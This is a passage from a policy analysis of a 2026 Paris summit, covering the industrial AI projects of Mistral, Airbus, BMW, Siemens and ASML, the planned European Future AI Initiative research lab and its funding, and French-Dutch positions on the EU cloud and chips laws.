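The reports do not specify how many centres there will be, where they will be, who will pay for them or which foundry will make the chips. TSMC's factory in Dresden could make some of the simpler chips once it is running. The most powerful driver-assistance processors need finer patterns than Dresden will offer, so TSMC or Samsung would probably have to make them in Asia or the United States. The centres could give European companies more say over what goes into their chips without making them much less dependent on foreign factories.

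### Aircraft and cars

Airbus and Mistral plan to use AI to develop the next generation of low-emission aircraft. Yehaiten mentions design, certification and production. BMW, Mistral and Siemens plan AI models to design and test vehicles and simulate their safety.

The two projects probably use similar methods. To simulate a crash, engineers divide a digital model of the car into millions of small pieces and calculate how each one bends or breaks during the impact. This can take hours on a large computer. Simulating airflow over a wing requires a comparable calculation. An AI model trained on many earlier simulations can estimate the result for a new shape in seconds, so engineers can try thousands of variants instead of dozens.

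The estimates become unreliable when a new design differs a lot from those in the training data. Engineers therefore use the AI model to pick promising designs and then check those with a full simulation and physical tests. This limits the gain most for radically new aircraft, where Airbus most needs help cutting emissions. Carmakers change their designs more gradually and have large archives of crash simulations, so the car project looks easier.

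It also has the clearest division of labour of the four projects. BMW has the engineering data, Siemens sells simulation software to manufacturers, and Mistral can train the models. The project needs no new factory or data centre, and BMW could start using the results on parts of a car before the whole system is ready.

Airbus has to show aviation authorities that an aircraft meets thousands of certification requirements, and a language model can help find the test result or calculation that supports each one. Engineers would still have to check the evidence, and the authorities would have to accept it.

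Both projects began before the summit. At an event in Paris on 28 May 2026, Mistral announced partnerships with Airbus and BMW and introduced a product called Mistral for Industrial Engineering. The Airbus deal runs for five years and includes defence work, according to Particle.news' *Mistral AI Accelerates Industrial Rollout and Confirms Defence Work at Paris Summit*. Siemens is new to the car project, and the only new part of the aircraft project may be its emphasis on lower emissions.

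### How firm the promises are

The joint statement of 2 September had called for "bankable projects" and "investment commitments". A lender cannot judge a project without knowing its cost, its expected income and who bears the losses if it fails. The reports from Paris give none of these details for the eight companies' projects.

| Project | Companies | What stands behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
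| Computing capacity | ASML, Mistral | An intention. Mistral has a budget for its own data centres, but nobody has published one for this project |
| Chip design centres | BMW, Siemens, Airbus, ASML | An intention |
| Low-emission aircraft | Airbus, Mistral | An intention within or alongside a five-year partnership, whose value is not public |
| Vehicle design and safety | BMW, Mistral, Siemens | An intention that builds on BMW's existing work with Mistral |

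Without figures, outsiders cannot yet hold the companies to much. The companies may have signed more detailed agreements in private. Large companies also often announce a joint project before they settle the budget, so the lack of figures does not mean they will abandon the plans.

Mistral is part of three of the four projects, more than any other company. Its engineers would have to work on aircraft, cars and data centres while trying to keep its general models competitive. The much larger industrial groups have less at stake, because each could buy models from another developer if Mistral fell behind.

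Hürriyet Daily News does not connect Ericsson, Nokia or SAP with any of the projects. All three belonged to the coalition from the start, and the opinion piece on Ericsson's website describes its signatories as sharing "the same value chain and scaling challenges". They may be interested in the group mainly because of what it asks of governments. They also have AI partners outside the group. SAP announced work with Mistral at the Berlin summit in 2025, but earlier that autumn it had agreed to build a service with OpenAI for the German public sector. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to invest $1 billion in Nokia.

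### The estimate of €150 billion a year

The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Yehaiten rightly calls this a projection. Euronews's summary shortened the estimate to "could generate up to 150 billion euros a year", which readers could mistake for revenue or investment.

None of these reports explains how the presidency arrived at the estimate or names an economist or institute that worked on it. They also give only the upper end of the range.

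The EU's GDP is roughly €19 trillion, so the estimate amounts to about 0.8 per cent:

150 billion / 19,000 billion ≈ 0.008

An economy growing by 1.5 per cent a year adds this much in about six months, so by the early 2030s Europe's economy would be about half a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. An effect of this size would be unremarkable for AI as a whole, but it is very large for four projects.

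The eight companies' published annual revenues add up to roughly €400 billion worldwide, including about €135 billion from BMW. (The other seven put their combined revenue at €417 billion in the spring, but their published figures add up to only about €265 billion.) Only part of the €400 billion counts towards GDP, since manufacturers such as Airbus and BMW pay most of their revenue to suppliers. If half is left after the eight pay their suppliers, they contribute €200 billion to GDP, much of it outside Europe. To add €150 billion on their own, they would have to increase that contribution by about three quarters within a decade through these projects alone.

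The presidency must therefore be counting gains in other companies, such as suppliers that adopt the same tools or factories that rent computing capacity from Mistral. These gains could be real, but estimating them requires assumptions about how many companies would use the technology and how much more productive it would make them. Small changes in those assumptions could halve or double the result.

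The projects' effect also depends on what would happen without them. A factory that could not use a Mistral model might use an American one and gain almost as much. In that case, the projects' effect would be only the difference between the two gains, plus any profits that stay in Europe. An estimate that counts the entire benefit of industrial AI would be far too high.

Timing is another problem, especially for aircraft. Airbus wants to bring the successor to its best-selling A320 into service in the second half of the 2030s, so its sales could hardly contribute to GDP by 2035, although development spending and faster production of existing models could. New car chips also take several years to design and test. The vehicle models could have an effect by 2030, but they are a small part of the economy.

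### The projects of 80 other companies

Another 80 companies, separate from the eight Tech Creators, presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. That amount is the combined size of the projects, not an annual effect on GDP, so it cannot be added to an annual GDP figure or used with one to calculate a rate of return.

The projects would average about €100 million each, enough for a substantial research programme or a small production line, but not for a modern chip factory. Mistral raised as much in September as all the projects are worth together, and ASML spent more than one and a half times that total on research and development in 2025. The organisers of the Berlin summit a year earlier counted about four times as much planned investment as was promised in Paris.

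Even so, the reports give a total value for the smaller projects but not for the large companies' four projects. They do not name the 80 companies or specify when the money would be spent or how much of it would come from governments. The companies may also have planned some of the spending before the summit, which is common when governments collect investment announcements for an event.

### Reactions from outside

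The first press reports mostly repeated the Élysée's description of the projects. *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, an article about Mistral's May event in the French AI magazine ActuIA, had been more skeptical. It said that concrete contracts remained sparse and that Mistral gave few financial details. The same criticism applies to the December projects, two of which involve the same partners.

TNW was more sympathetic in September. It thought it fitting that manufacturers had led both of the last two funding rounds for Mistral, a company that wants customers to control the infrastructure their AI runs on. But it left open whether Mistral's argument that control now matters more than having the most powerful model was "analysis or marketing". For the Paris projects, Mistral is a sensible partner if BMW and Airbus can get most of the benefit from a model somewhat behind the best, but if the best models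 turn out to be much better at engineering, the companies will have to choose between control and performance.

In June, The Next Web reported objections to the coalition's closeness to the Commission. Those objections also become more serious once the companies have joint projects. Until then, the companies had lobbied mainly for lighter rules and other changes that would affect many businesses. Now they could also seek public money for their own projects from some of the leaders who came to the Élysée to support them.

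## The shared research lab launched at the summit

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a planned non-profit laboratory for long-term, open AI research. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it at the summit with the European Commission and private partners. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper. The founders have announced more than €1 billion for the first phase. They also hope to add time on public supercomputers, which could be worth even more but is the least certain part of the plan.

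### Where the idea came from

The lab, EFAI, is very probably the successor to an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, so it does not seem to have begun as a French-Dutch project. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the earlier plan, which was for a non-profit "European Frontier AI Initiative". It had the same initials as EFAI and two of the same governments behind it. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) traces a Commission project of that name to the Apply AI Strategy, the EU's plan for bringing AI into more industries and public services.

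If this is right, the Netherlands and four other countries later joined a Franco-German plan. Jetten was on stage for the launch because he co-chaired the summit, so his presence is not evidence that the Dutch designed the lab.

### What it would research

The name change from "Frontier" to "Future" fits the research plans. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes the programme under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". Large language models, the technology behind most chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. EFAI is supposed to look for what could come after them and help researchers turn their results into start-ups.

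Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a FrenchWeb article, gives models of the physical world as an example. These models predict how a scene will change, such as where a box will end up if a robot pushes it. A robot could use these predictions to compare several movements before making one. Such planning would suit Europe's manufacturers, but researchers do not yet know whether the approach will outperform language models that also learn from images and video.

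The EU already has other related programmes. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund a single project that will train a frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In November the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a network of institutes from 17 countries, won a Commission contest to pilot a "virtual institute" for AI research, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). EFAI has a longer horizon than the competition and, unlike the virtual institute, has one dedicated lab. All three will still need many of the same researchers and supercomputers.

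### The legal form and who would govern

The founding countries want to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that EU countries can create to run a digital project together. The EU introduced this form in December 2022. An EDIC can hire staff, sign contracts and own equipment in its own name, so the countries do not need to negotiate a treaty or put one national institute in charge. Setting one up takes four steps:

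1. At least three EU countries apply to the Commission with draft statutes and a description of the project. The country that will host the EDIC also has to recognise it as an international body for tax purposes.
2. The Commission checks whether the application meets the legal conditions.
3. A committee of representatives from all EU countries votes on the Commission's draft decision.
4. The Commission adopts the decision, and the EDIC comes into existence when that decision takes effect.

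Every EDIC has an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints the director. Companies may become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must keep a majority of the votes. The Commission takes part without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that receive money from EU programmes it manages itself.

These rules would stop private partners from outvoting governments inside the EDIC. They would not apply in the same way if the companies paid for the lab through a separate foundation or contract, so the agreement between the two sides matters as much as the statutes.

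EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). IDEAS also belongs to the virtual institute, and this overlap could help the two projects avoid duplicating work.

### How the sums fit together

The founders have given three amounts, in words that differ in how firmly they bind anyone.

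| Contribution | Total | Per year | The founders' wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | More than €1 billion | Not stated | It "will provide" this amount |
| Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD | €800 million over five years | €160 million | An "initial seed commitment" |
| Time on public computers | 500 million GPU-hours over five years | 100 million GPU-hours | The countries are "planning" it |

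The €800 million is most likely part of the €1 billion, because the founders mention it straight after the total as money to get started. In that case, more than €200 million would have to come from governments, the EU or further partners. The wording could also mean that the two amounts are separate and total more than €1.8 billion, but a government would normally announce the larger figure.

The computing time is probably extra. If it instead made up the missing €200 million, each GPU-hour would be valued at about €0.40, little more than the cost of the electricity.

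The private money is the firmest of the three, but a "commitment" can include contributions in kind, and both named partners sell things an AI lab needs. Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarkets Lidl and Kaufland. It runs a cloud business and is planning a joint project with Bull, a French maker of supercomputers. *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a “Franco-German foundation* (Kelly, 2026) describes the project as an independent European AI and cloud infrastructure. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips and bought Silo AI, a research company in Helsinki, in 2024.

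AMD has a good commercial reason to join. Most AI researchers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, and a prominent lab using AMD's chips would produce software and train engineers that could benefit AMD for years.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processor. A year has 8,760 hours, so the planned annual amount corresponds to:

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 processors running all year

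Computers stop for maintenance and sit partly idle between jobs, so the lab would need about 13,400 processors at 85 per cent use. Mistral already has 18,000 in its first data centre near Paris.

Cloud companies have typically charged €2 to €3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that many data centres still use. At that rate, the computing would be worth €200–300 million a year, or €1–1.5 billion over five years. Public computing would be the lab's largest resource, worth more than the entire private contribution. The partners who would provide it have so far said only that they are planning to do so.

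How much work a GPU-hour provides depends heavily on the chip. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly three times as fast for AI training as those in Leonardo, an older machine in Bologna. If the countries supplied mainly hours on older computers, the lab could get about a third as much work done with the same number of GPU-hours.

A leading laboratory works on another scale. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025. At about 2.4 kilowatts per processor, the estimate for Mistral's data centre near Paris, EFAI's 11,400 processors would draw about 27 megawatts:

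1,900 / 27 ≈ 70

In 2025, OpenAI thus had about 70 times as much capacity as EFAI plans to have, measured by power, and it has kept building since. OpenAI uses much of its capacity to answer customers' requests, but even if only a tenth went to research, that would be seven times EFAI's planned supply.

### What the Netherlands contributes

The Dutch share of EFAI's funding is not public. It most likely comes from the €120 million that the cabinet set aside in September for an EU-wide AI project. The AI plan that the government sent to parliament on 6 November included no other amount (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). Laurens Dassen, who leads the pro-European party Volt, called the plan a "toothless tiger" because it had no real budget.

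Neither Gore-Langton nor IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) names the European project, which may well not be EFAI. IO+ writes that the money, available from 2027, should strengthen the Dutch and European AI "value chain", which sounds more like industrial subsidies than basic research. That description would fit the joint industrial AI project that Krempl reported in September, the same month the cabinet reserved the funds.

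The Netherlands would struggle to supply much computing power soon. If the seven countries split the 100 million GPU-hours equally, each would have to supply about 14 million a year, which would take 1,600 GPUs running continuously. If they split the hours by economic size, the Dutch would still need about 1,100. Their national supercomputer, Snellius in Amsterdam, has around 640, and scientists throughout the country already use them.

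A new public AI computing centre in Groningen could make up the difference. The Dutch government, the region and the EU have reserved about €200 million for it. In early 2027, only a few months before EFAI is due to open, the government intends to present a plan for the centre and an estimate of how much computing power the country needs.

People may be easier to contribute. Amsterdam and Delft have strong university groups in machine learning, and ASML employs thousands of engineers who know how to combine physical models with data. But EFAI would have to recruit them from employers that also need them.

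### The case for a public lab

The founders argue that some research suits neither venture funds nor universities. According to the Élysée, it is "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. A venture fund normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years, so it prefers research that leads to a product well before then. A doctoral student can try an idea on a few processors but cannot test whether it still works on thousands.

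Open research also has benefits that a company cannot charge for. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built businesses on it. The leading companies have since become much more secretive. A lab that published its methods and failed experiments could save hundreds of European companies and universities from repeating the same work.

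Europe has tried this on a smaller scale. In 2022 about a thousand researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Training took about 1.1 million GPU-hours, roughly a ninetieth of what EFAI would have each year. BLOOM was one of the largest open models of its time and gave many academics their first experience of training at that size, but better models soon appeared. EFAI's five-year budget would let a permanent team build on its own results, which the BLOOM volunteers could not easily do.

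However, private investors are more patient than the founders suggest. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Meta to found a company in Paris that works on models of the physical world. It raised just over $1 billion in March 2026, more than all of EFAI's private partners together have promised over five years. Investors will evidently pay for speculative research by someone as famous as LeCun. The case for EFAI is stronger for lesser-known researchers and for results no company would want to publish.

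Publishing everything also has a drawback, because American and Chinese companies could read EFAI's papers and try the best ideas on far larger computers before any European start-up could. The founders would presumably answer that expertise is harder to copy than papers, and keeping experienced people in Europe is one of the lab's stated aims. CFG also lists suitable security measures among the conditions for success, and these could limit how much the lab publishes if its work became dangerous or commercially valuable.

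### Scale and pay

EFAI could not match the leading companies at training the largest models. Two weeks before the launch, 54 entrepreneurs and scientists, including LeCun, signed a letter calling for radically higher AI investment in the next EU budget, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026). They clearly saw existing efforts as too small, though they were not judging EFAI itself and some of them could gain from the extra spending.

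The lab can be useful without winning that contest. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI could do about 36 runs of that size a year, or thousands of smaller experiments, which is plenty for testing new designs whose advantages show up at small scale. Some abilities of AI models have appeared only with much more computing, so EFAI could miss ideas whose advantages appear only at larger scale.

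Pay is harder to work around. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's employees received shares averaging about $1.5 million a year per employee. At that rate, EFAI's entire €160 million a year from private partners would pay for little more than 100 people. At €200,000 a year per person, including taxes and overheads, 300 researchers would cost €60 million and leave €100 million for everything else.

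Many good scientists would accept the lower salary to publish freely, choose their own problems and live in Europe, but they would be less willing if they had to wait months for computing time. The public computing hours therefore matter for recruitment as well as research.

### Slow approvals

The earlier Frontier initiative was due to start in the first quarter of 2026, according to CFG. If EFAI is its successor, the launch came at least eight months late, and the lab will not open for another four to seven months. The EU's call for projects to build very large AI data centres was also delayed. In December 2025, Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality* gave January or February 2026 as the expected date, but the Commission opened the call on 30 July, Euronews reported.

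Such delays are damaging in a field that changes within months. In a report published two days before the summit, an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to stay in the race with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026). A good part of that time will have passed before EFAI can produce any results.

The Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals for the EDIC. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also have some practice, having set one up in 2025 to support open-source software and other shared digital tools. But the seven governments still have to agree on a seat, statutes and a director, and their parliaments have to approve the money. Each supercomputer also has its own owners and rules for dividing up time, and giving hours to EFAI leaves fewer for other scientists.

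### American chips

The lab would probably run almost entirely on chips from American companies. LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer that the EU and six countries have ordered for Finland, shows which parts European suppliers can provide. Bull will build it for €388 million with European technology for cooling and for connecting the processors, but the processors themselves will come from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). EFAI would have to share the machine, because it will serve both companies and academic researchers, as Kutilainen (2026) writes for the Finnish operator, CSC, in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

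Using both AMD and Nvidia protects the lab if one company raises its prices or runs short of chips, but not against the US government, which can restrict exports by either. AMD is a founding partner of a project for European sovereignty, yet it would have to obey an American order to stop deliveries or support.

As with Mistral's data centres, a long dispute with Washington is a greater danger than a sudden cut-off, because EFAI would need newer processors within its first five years. The Dutch government has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI infrastructure, so at least one founder is trying to secure its access to American technology rather than do without it.

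## What the partnership asks of European industrial policy

France and the Netherlands want the EU to buy more European technology, simplify its rules and put more money into chips, cloud computing and AI. They agree more on these aims than on how to achieve them. French governments have long favoured subsidies and preferences for European companies. The Dutch government now accepts both under certain conditions but is still reluctant to pay for them through a larger EU budget.

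### Who has to agree

The Élysée's Paris industrial call places a section headed "Industrial projects show both the opportunity and the challenge" before the conditions for success and the call for action. This order suggests that the projects also serve as an argument that companies are ready to invest but politicians have to improve the conditions.

The French and Dutch governments wrote in the introduction to their joint declaration, published on the Élysée's website, that they wanted to make the EU "a sovereign power, able to act independently".

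In their joint statement of 2 September 2026, published by the Government of the Netherlands, France and the Netherlands asked for European content criteria, better protection of sensitive cloud data, streamlined regulation and large equity investments. The companies had made some of the same requests in their spring letter, available on Ericsson's website, but they also wanted easier mergers, which the governments left out.

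| Request | Where it stood in the second half of 2026 | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European preference in digital purchasing | Part of the draft cloud and chips laws of 3 June | European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments |
| Simpler rules | Six of twelve packages agreed by August | Same |
| Easier mergers | Commission reviewing its guidelines | The Commission |
| A new European technology equity fund | An idea without a detailed proposal | Depends on its design and the EU budget |
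| More EU money for technology | Under negotiation for 2028–2034 | All 27 governments, with Parliament's consent |

France has about 15 per cent of the EU's population and the Netherlands 4 per cent, so they need many allies to reach the 65 per cent required for a qualified majority. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany has about 19 per cent, so France, the Netherlands and Germany could block a proposal with any fourth country.

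### Two traditions

French governments have often been both shareholder and customer of the companies they wanted to build up, with mixed results. Airbus, of which the French state still owns almost 11 per cent, became one of the world's two large makers of airliners. The computer maker Bull, which France nationalised in 1982, lost money for years, and the state has since bought it a second time. France still offers "some of the highest levels of public support to businesses", according to the OECD's *Strengthening industrial competitiveness*.

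The Dutch state drew the opposite lesson from its own failures and grew wary of rescuing companies. The shipbuilding group RSV went bankrupt in 1983 after receiving more than two billion guilders in aid, and a parliamentary inquiry made such rescues politically damaging. In 1996 the government let the aircraft maker Fokker fail. Since then it has preferred to improve the conditions for business, as in 2024, when it put €2.5 billion into housing, transport, education and the power grid around Eindhoven to keep ASML from expanding elsewhere.

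But the contrast has never been complete. ASML received Dutch and European research subsidies when it was small. In 2019 the Dutch state infuriated the French government by secretly buying 14 per cent of Air France-KLM to match the French state's stake.

Dutch policy has moved further since then. Peter Wennink, who led ASML until 2024, wrote a report for the government in December 2025 on how the country could stay prosperous. He estimated that it needed €151–187 billion in extra investment over ten years, most of it private. He wanted the government to concentrate on a few fields, including AI and digital technology, and to set up a national investment bank. Wennink is obviously sympathetic to large technology companies because of his former job, but the cabinet has adopted much of his approach and cites its response to his report as one of the foundations of its technology policy.

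The Dutch cabinet set limits on this change in its *Fiche* (2026) of 10 July, an assessment for parliament of the EU's plans for technological sovereignty. The cabinet wrote that sovereignty must not become an excuse for protectionism or for cutting ties with other countries. It accepts state intervention where markets are distorted or a dependence is risky, provided the measures are proportionate and respect trade agreements.

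French and Dutch ministers also shared some common ground before Jetten took office. Both countries supported the Berlin Declaration of November 2025, in which 18 governments called for simpler rules, leadership in industrial AI and "European lead markets", according to the Council of the EU. In a lead market, governments create early demand for a new product, for example by buying it themselves.

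### European preference

Macron argued for a European preference at the Adopt AI congress in November 2025. According to Science|Business' *Europe must be less naïve and support homegrown technologies*, he said that China buys only Chinese technology and the United States prefers American suppliers, while the EU in practice favours suppliers from outside Europe. He wanted public buyers to prefer European suppliers, and the EU to apply sovereignty criteria when choosing its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. He also asked large companies to buy European products when these were competitive.

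The simplest form of preference reserves contracts for European suppliers. A milder form gives them extra points. Suppose a hospital group wants a cloud service and awards 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for value added in Europe. An American company offers €10 million and a European one €11 million, for services of the same quality:

| | American bid | European bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
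| Price points (60 × lowest price / own price) | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Quality points | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Points for European value | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 86.0 | 88.5 |

The European company wins although it charges 10 per cent more, and it could charge up to about €11.5 million and still win. If the hospital group gave 20 points for European value and 20 for quality, and the bidders earned the same fractions of those points, that limit would rise to about €13.6 million. The weight of the European-value criterion therefore determines how much extra taxpayers may have to pay, and a law that introduces the criterion without limiting its weight leaves much of that decision to each buyer.

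In April 2026 the Dutch cabinet set five conditions for favouring European solutions, in a footnote to the Dutch government's *An integrated approach for the EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). The preference should:

1. apply only to selected critical areas;
2. be temporary;
3. come into play only where other instruments fail;
4. include European partners;
5. respect the EU's international commitments.

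Five months later, the Netherlands and France agreed on criteria that were "targeted and proportionate". "Targeted" covers the first condition, and "proportionate" could cover some of the others, but the September statement contains no time limit and does not describe the preference as a last resort. The Dutch evidently made some concessions to get a text both governments could sign. They may still insist on all five conditions in the negotiations on the laws.

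The agreement covers only "the digital sector and infrastructures". In the same month, the Netherlands and eleven other countries, including Germany and Italy, opposed the strict European preference that France wants for defence projects in the next EU budget, according to Euractiv's *Douze pays s’opposent à la volonté française d’une préférence européenne*. Yet Italy had sided with France on cars in March, when Martin and Urso (2026) argued in *Joint Declaration by Ministers Sebastien Martin and Adolfo Urso* for a stronger "European dimension" in the industry to protect jobs. France seems to look for different partners in each sector, and the Netherlands is its partner for technology.

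Trade law limits what any of them can do. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, the EU has to give companies from the United States, Japan and other members equal access to many public contracts. China has not joined, so the EU can legally exclude Chinese suppliers more easily than American ones, although American companies have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. The agreement allows exceptions for security, which the EU is likely to use for the most sensitive data.

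Companies that buy technology have mixed feelings about this. In their *Joint Declaration on Digital Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty*, four associations of business users (Beltug, France's Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE) called on governments to state their ambitions for sovereignty clearly, but "not to close themselves off from the rest of the world". Their members want more choice and would have to pay for a preference that left them with less. The usual reply is that the extra cost insures buyers against losing access. This is convincing for a tax office or a hospital, which cannot stop working for a month while it changes supplier, but much less so for software that a buyer could replace in a day.

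### The cloud law

The Cloud and AI Development Act would turn this preference into binding rules. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets US authorities order American cloud providers, which rent out computers and software over the internet, to hand over data even if it is stored in Europe. American sanctions are another risk. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, but the case strongly affected Dutch politicians.

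The Commission proposes four levels of assurance for cloud services. A provider can declare for itself that it meets the first, but needs an independent audit for the other three. Providers from outside the EU can reach the third level only if their home country meets several conditions, including giving European cloud companies equal access to its market and public contracts.

The Dutch government's *Fiche* (2026) of 26 June explains how public bodies would use these levels:

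1. Each country assesses the cloud services behind its critical public functions. It considers how sensitive the data is, whether a foreign government could get access and what would happen if the service stopped.
2. It chooses a level for each function, which must be at least the second.
3. The Commission reviews the choice and can impose a different level.
4. If a public body has to change provider, it does so within twelve months.
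5. From then on, it awards contracts only to providers with the required level. It can make an exception if no recognised provider offers the service, if earlier tenders found no suitable bidder or if the cost would be disproportionate.

Buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to European industry. Governments would aim to give 25 per cent of their cloud and AI contracts to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

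To get France's SecNumCloud label, a cloud provider must be protected from non-European law, and no single non-European shareholder may own more than 24 per cent of it. France spent years trying to get similar requirements into an EU certification scheme, but the Netherlands and other countries resisted. In September 2026 the two governments jointly called for an "ambitious and protective" European framework, with particular attention to foreign laws that apply in Europe. This is probably the clearest case of the Dutch moving towards the French position.

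The Dutch cabinet doubts that every critical function needs the second level, and it wants the Commission to explain why the most critical sectors, including defence, might need the fourth. But it supports the criterion for European value as a way to strengthen European suppliers "without excluding partners". It would like the criterion to cover chips too.

At home, the Dutch cabinet is going further than its reservations suggest. Its 2022 cloud policy treated nearly all foreign countries alike, but it has since added a 30 per cent target, evidently for the share of European services, in a revised version. It also intends to restrict public bodies to sovereign generative AI, though it was still working out what this would mean in practice.

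The two countries' interests differ more over data centres. Each member state that hosts them would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where permits may take no longer than twelve months. France has plenty of nuclear electricity and wants more data centres, while the Netherlands has an overloaded power grid and has banned new hyperscale data centres, the largest type, almost everywhere since January 2024. The Dutch cabinet argues that the zones interfere with national planning and that the EU treaties give the Commission no proper legal basis for them. If the Dutch get their way, the law will do less to add computing capacity, one of Macron's main aims for the summit.

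### The chips law

In 2023 the EU adopted its first Chips Act, aiming to raise its share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030. Two years later, the European Court of Auditors warned that the EU would probably reach only about 12 per cent. By then the Dutch had already begun to build support for a new law. They started the Semicon Coalition with eight other countries in March 2025, and all 27 member states had joined by September, according to the Dutch government's *All EU countries join Semicon Coalition to secure technological leadership* (2025).

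The Commission's proposal, Chips Act 2.0, would use three main instruments:

- **Strategic projects.** Companies from several countries could get faster permits and public money for a project anywhere in the chip supply chain, from design to packaging.
- **Public purchasing.** Buyers in critical sectors could consider how secure a chip's supply is as well as its price. If the risk of a shortage became serious enough, they would have to. The Commission could later extend this duty to private companies in vulnerable sectors.
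- **Crisis powers.** Governments could buy chips jointly in a severe shortage, and the Commission could order chipmakers to serve critical customers first.

The proposal already names one strategic project, a European factory that would combine advanced chipmaking with advanced packaging. The Commission expects companies and governments to invest about €40 billion in advanced manufacturing, and puts the public share at €15 billion. That would be a lot of money for Europe, but at the start of 2026 TSMC alone planned to invest $52–56 billion that year.

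In its *Fiche* (2026), the Dutch cabinet supports the proposed chips law in outline but considers it too defensive. It argues that Europe gains more security by making other countries depend on it than by copying factories that already exist elsewhere. It therefore wants the next generation of chipmaking machines to be one of the law's "Grand Challenges", large programmes that concentrate European research on a common goal, which would suit ASML very well. The cabinet also wants governments, not the Commission, to have the main say in choosing projects.

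At the summit, von der Leyen argued that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. In August she had told French employers that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials, and 90 per cent of some rare earths, from China (von der Leyen, 2026, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*). She said that Europe had seen how others could use this dependence as leverage, and recommended "derisking without breaking ties".

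Her rule is sensible because Europe cannot afford to replace every foreign supplier. But the danger of a dependence depends not only on the share that comes from one country, but also on how likely a cut-off is, how much damage it would do and how long it would take to find another supplier. A cheap component can need another supplier more urgently than an advanced one, as carmakers found when they ran out of Nexperia's chips in 2025.

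Nexperia is also a good argument against relying on the Dutch approach alone. China stopped those exports even though it badly wanted ASML's machines, so being indispensable in one product did not protect Europe in another. But the Dutch are right that a factory does not end dependence if its customers still need American designs and software. The EU could follow both approaches by stockpiling cheap, essential goods and finding second suppliers for them, while spending its research money on fields where it already leads. An advanced chip factory fits neither category well, and the cabinet expects it to divide the member states.

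The cabinet and the Commission also disagree about which companies count as European. Under the draft, only a "domestic undertaking" could lead a strategic project, and one test is whether European owners hold more than 50 per cent. The cabinet calls this too strict and wants to make sure that essentially Dutch or European companies qualify. It names no companies, but depending on how officials count shares, the test could exclude ASML and NXP, two of the most important European companies, because both have many American shareholders.

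The Dutch want the law to be tougher in one respect, criticising the lack of a direct obligation for large European projects such as AI gigafactories. France had already asked for sovereignty criteria in choosing the gigafactories, so the two governments are close on this point. An obligation to use European chips would be hard to apply to the main processors, which would still have to come from American companies, but it could work for networking, power supply and security chips.

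### Simpler rules and easier mergers

Almost everyone at the summit could support simpler rules. The Commission has proposed twelve "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. Von der Leyen expected them to save companies about €17 billion a year. By August, governments and Parliament had agreed on measures worth €6 billion of that. The full saving would be less than 0.1 per cent of the EU's GDP.

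She also wants a single European company form, EU Inc. Founders could register a company online within 48 hours for less than €100 and use the same legal form in all 27 EU countries, instead of dealing with more than 60 national ones. Macron called this the best simplification of all. It would help start-ups that want investors from several countries, but it would matter less to the eight Tech Creators, which have long had subsidiaries and lawyers all over Europe.

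Barriers between member states probably matter more than paperwork. Von der Leyen compared them to tariffs of up to 45 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. The International Monetary Fund derived these estimates from how much more people trade within their own country than with others. The figures therefore include the effects of language and taste, which EU law cannot remove.

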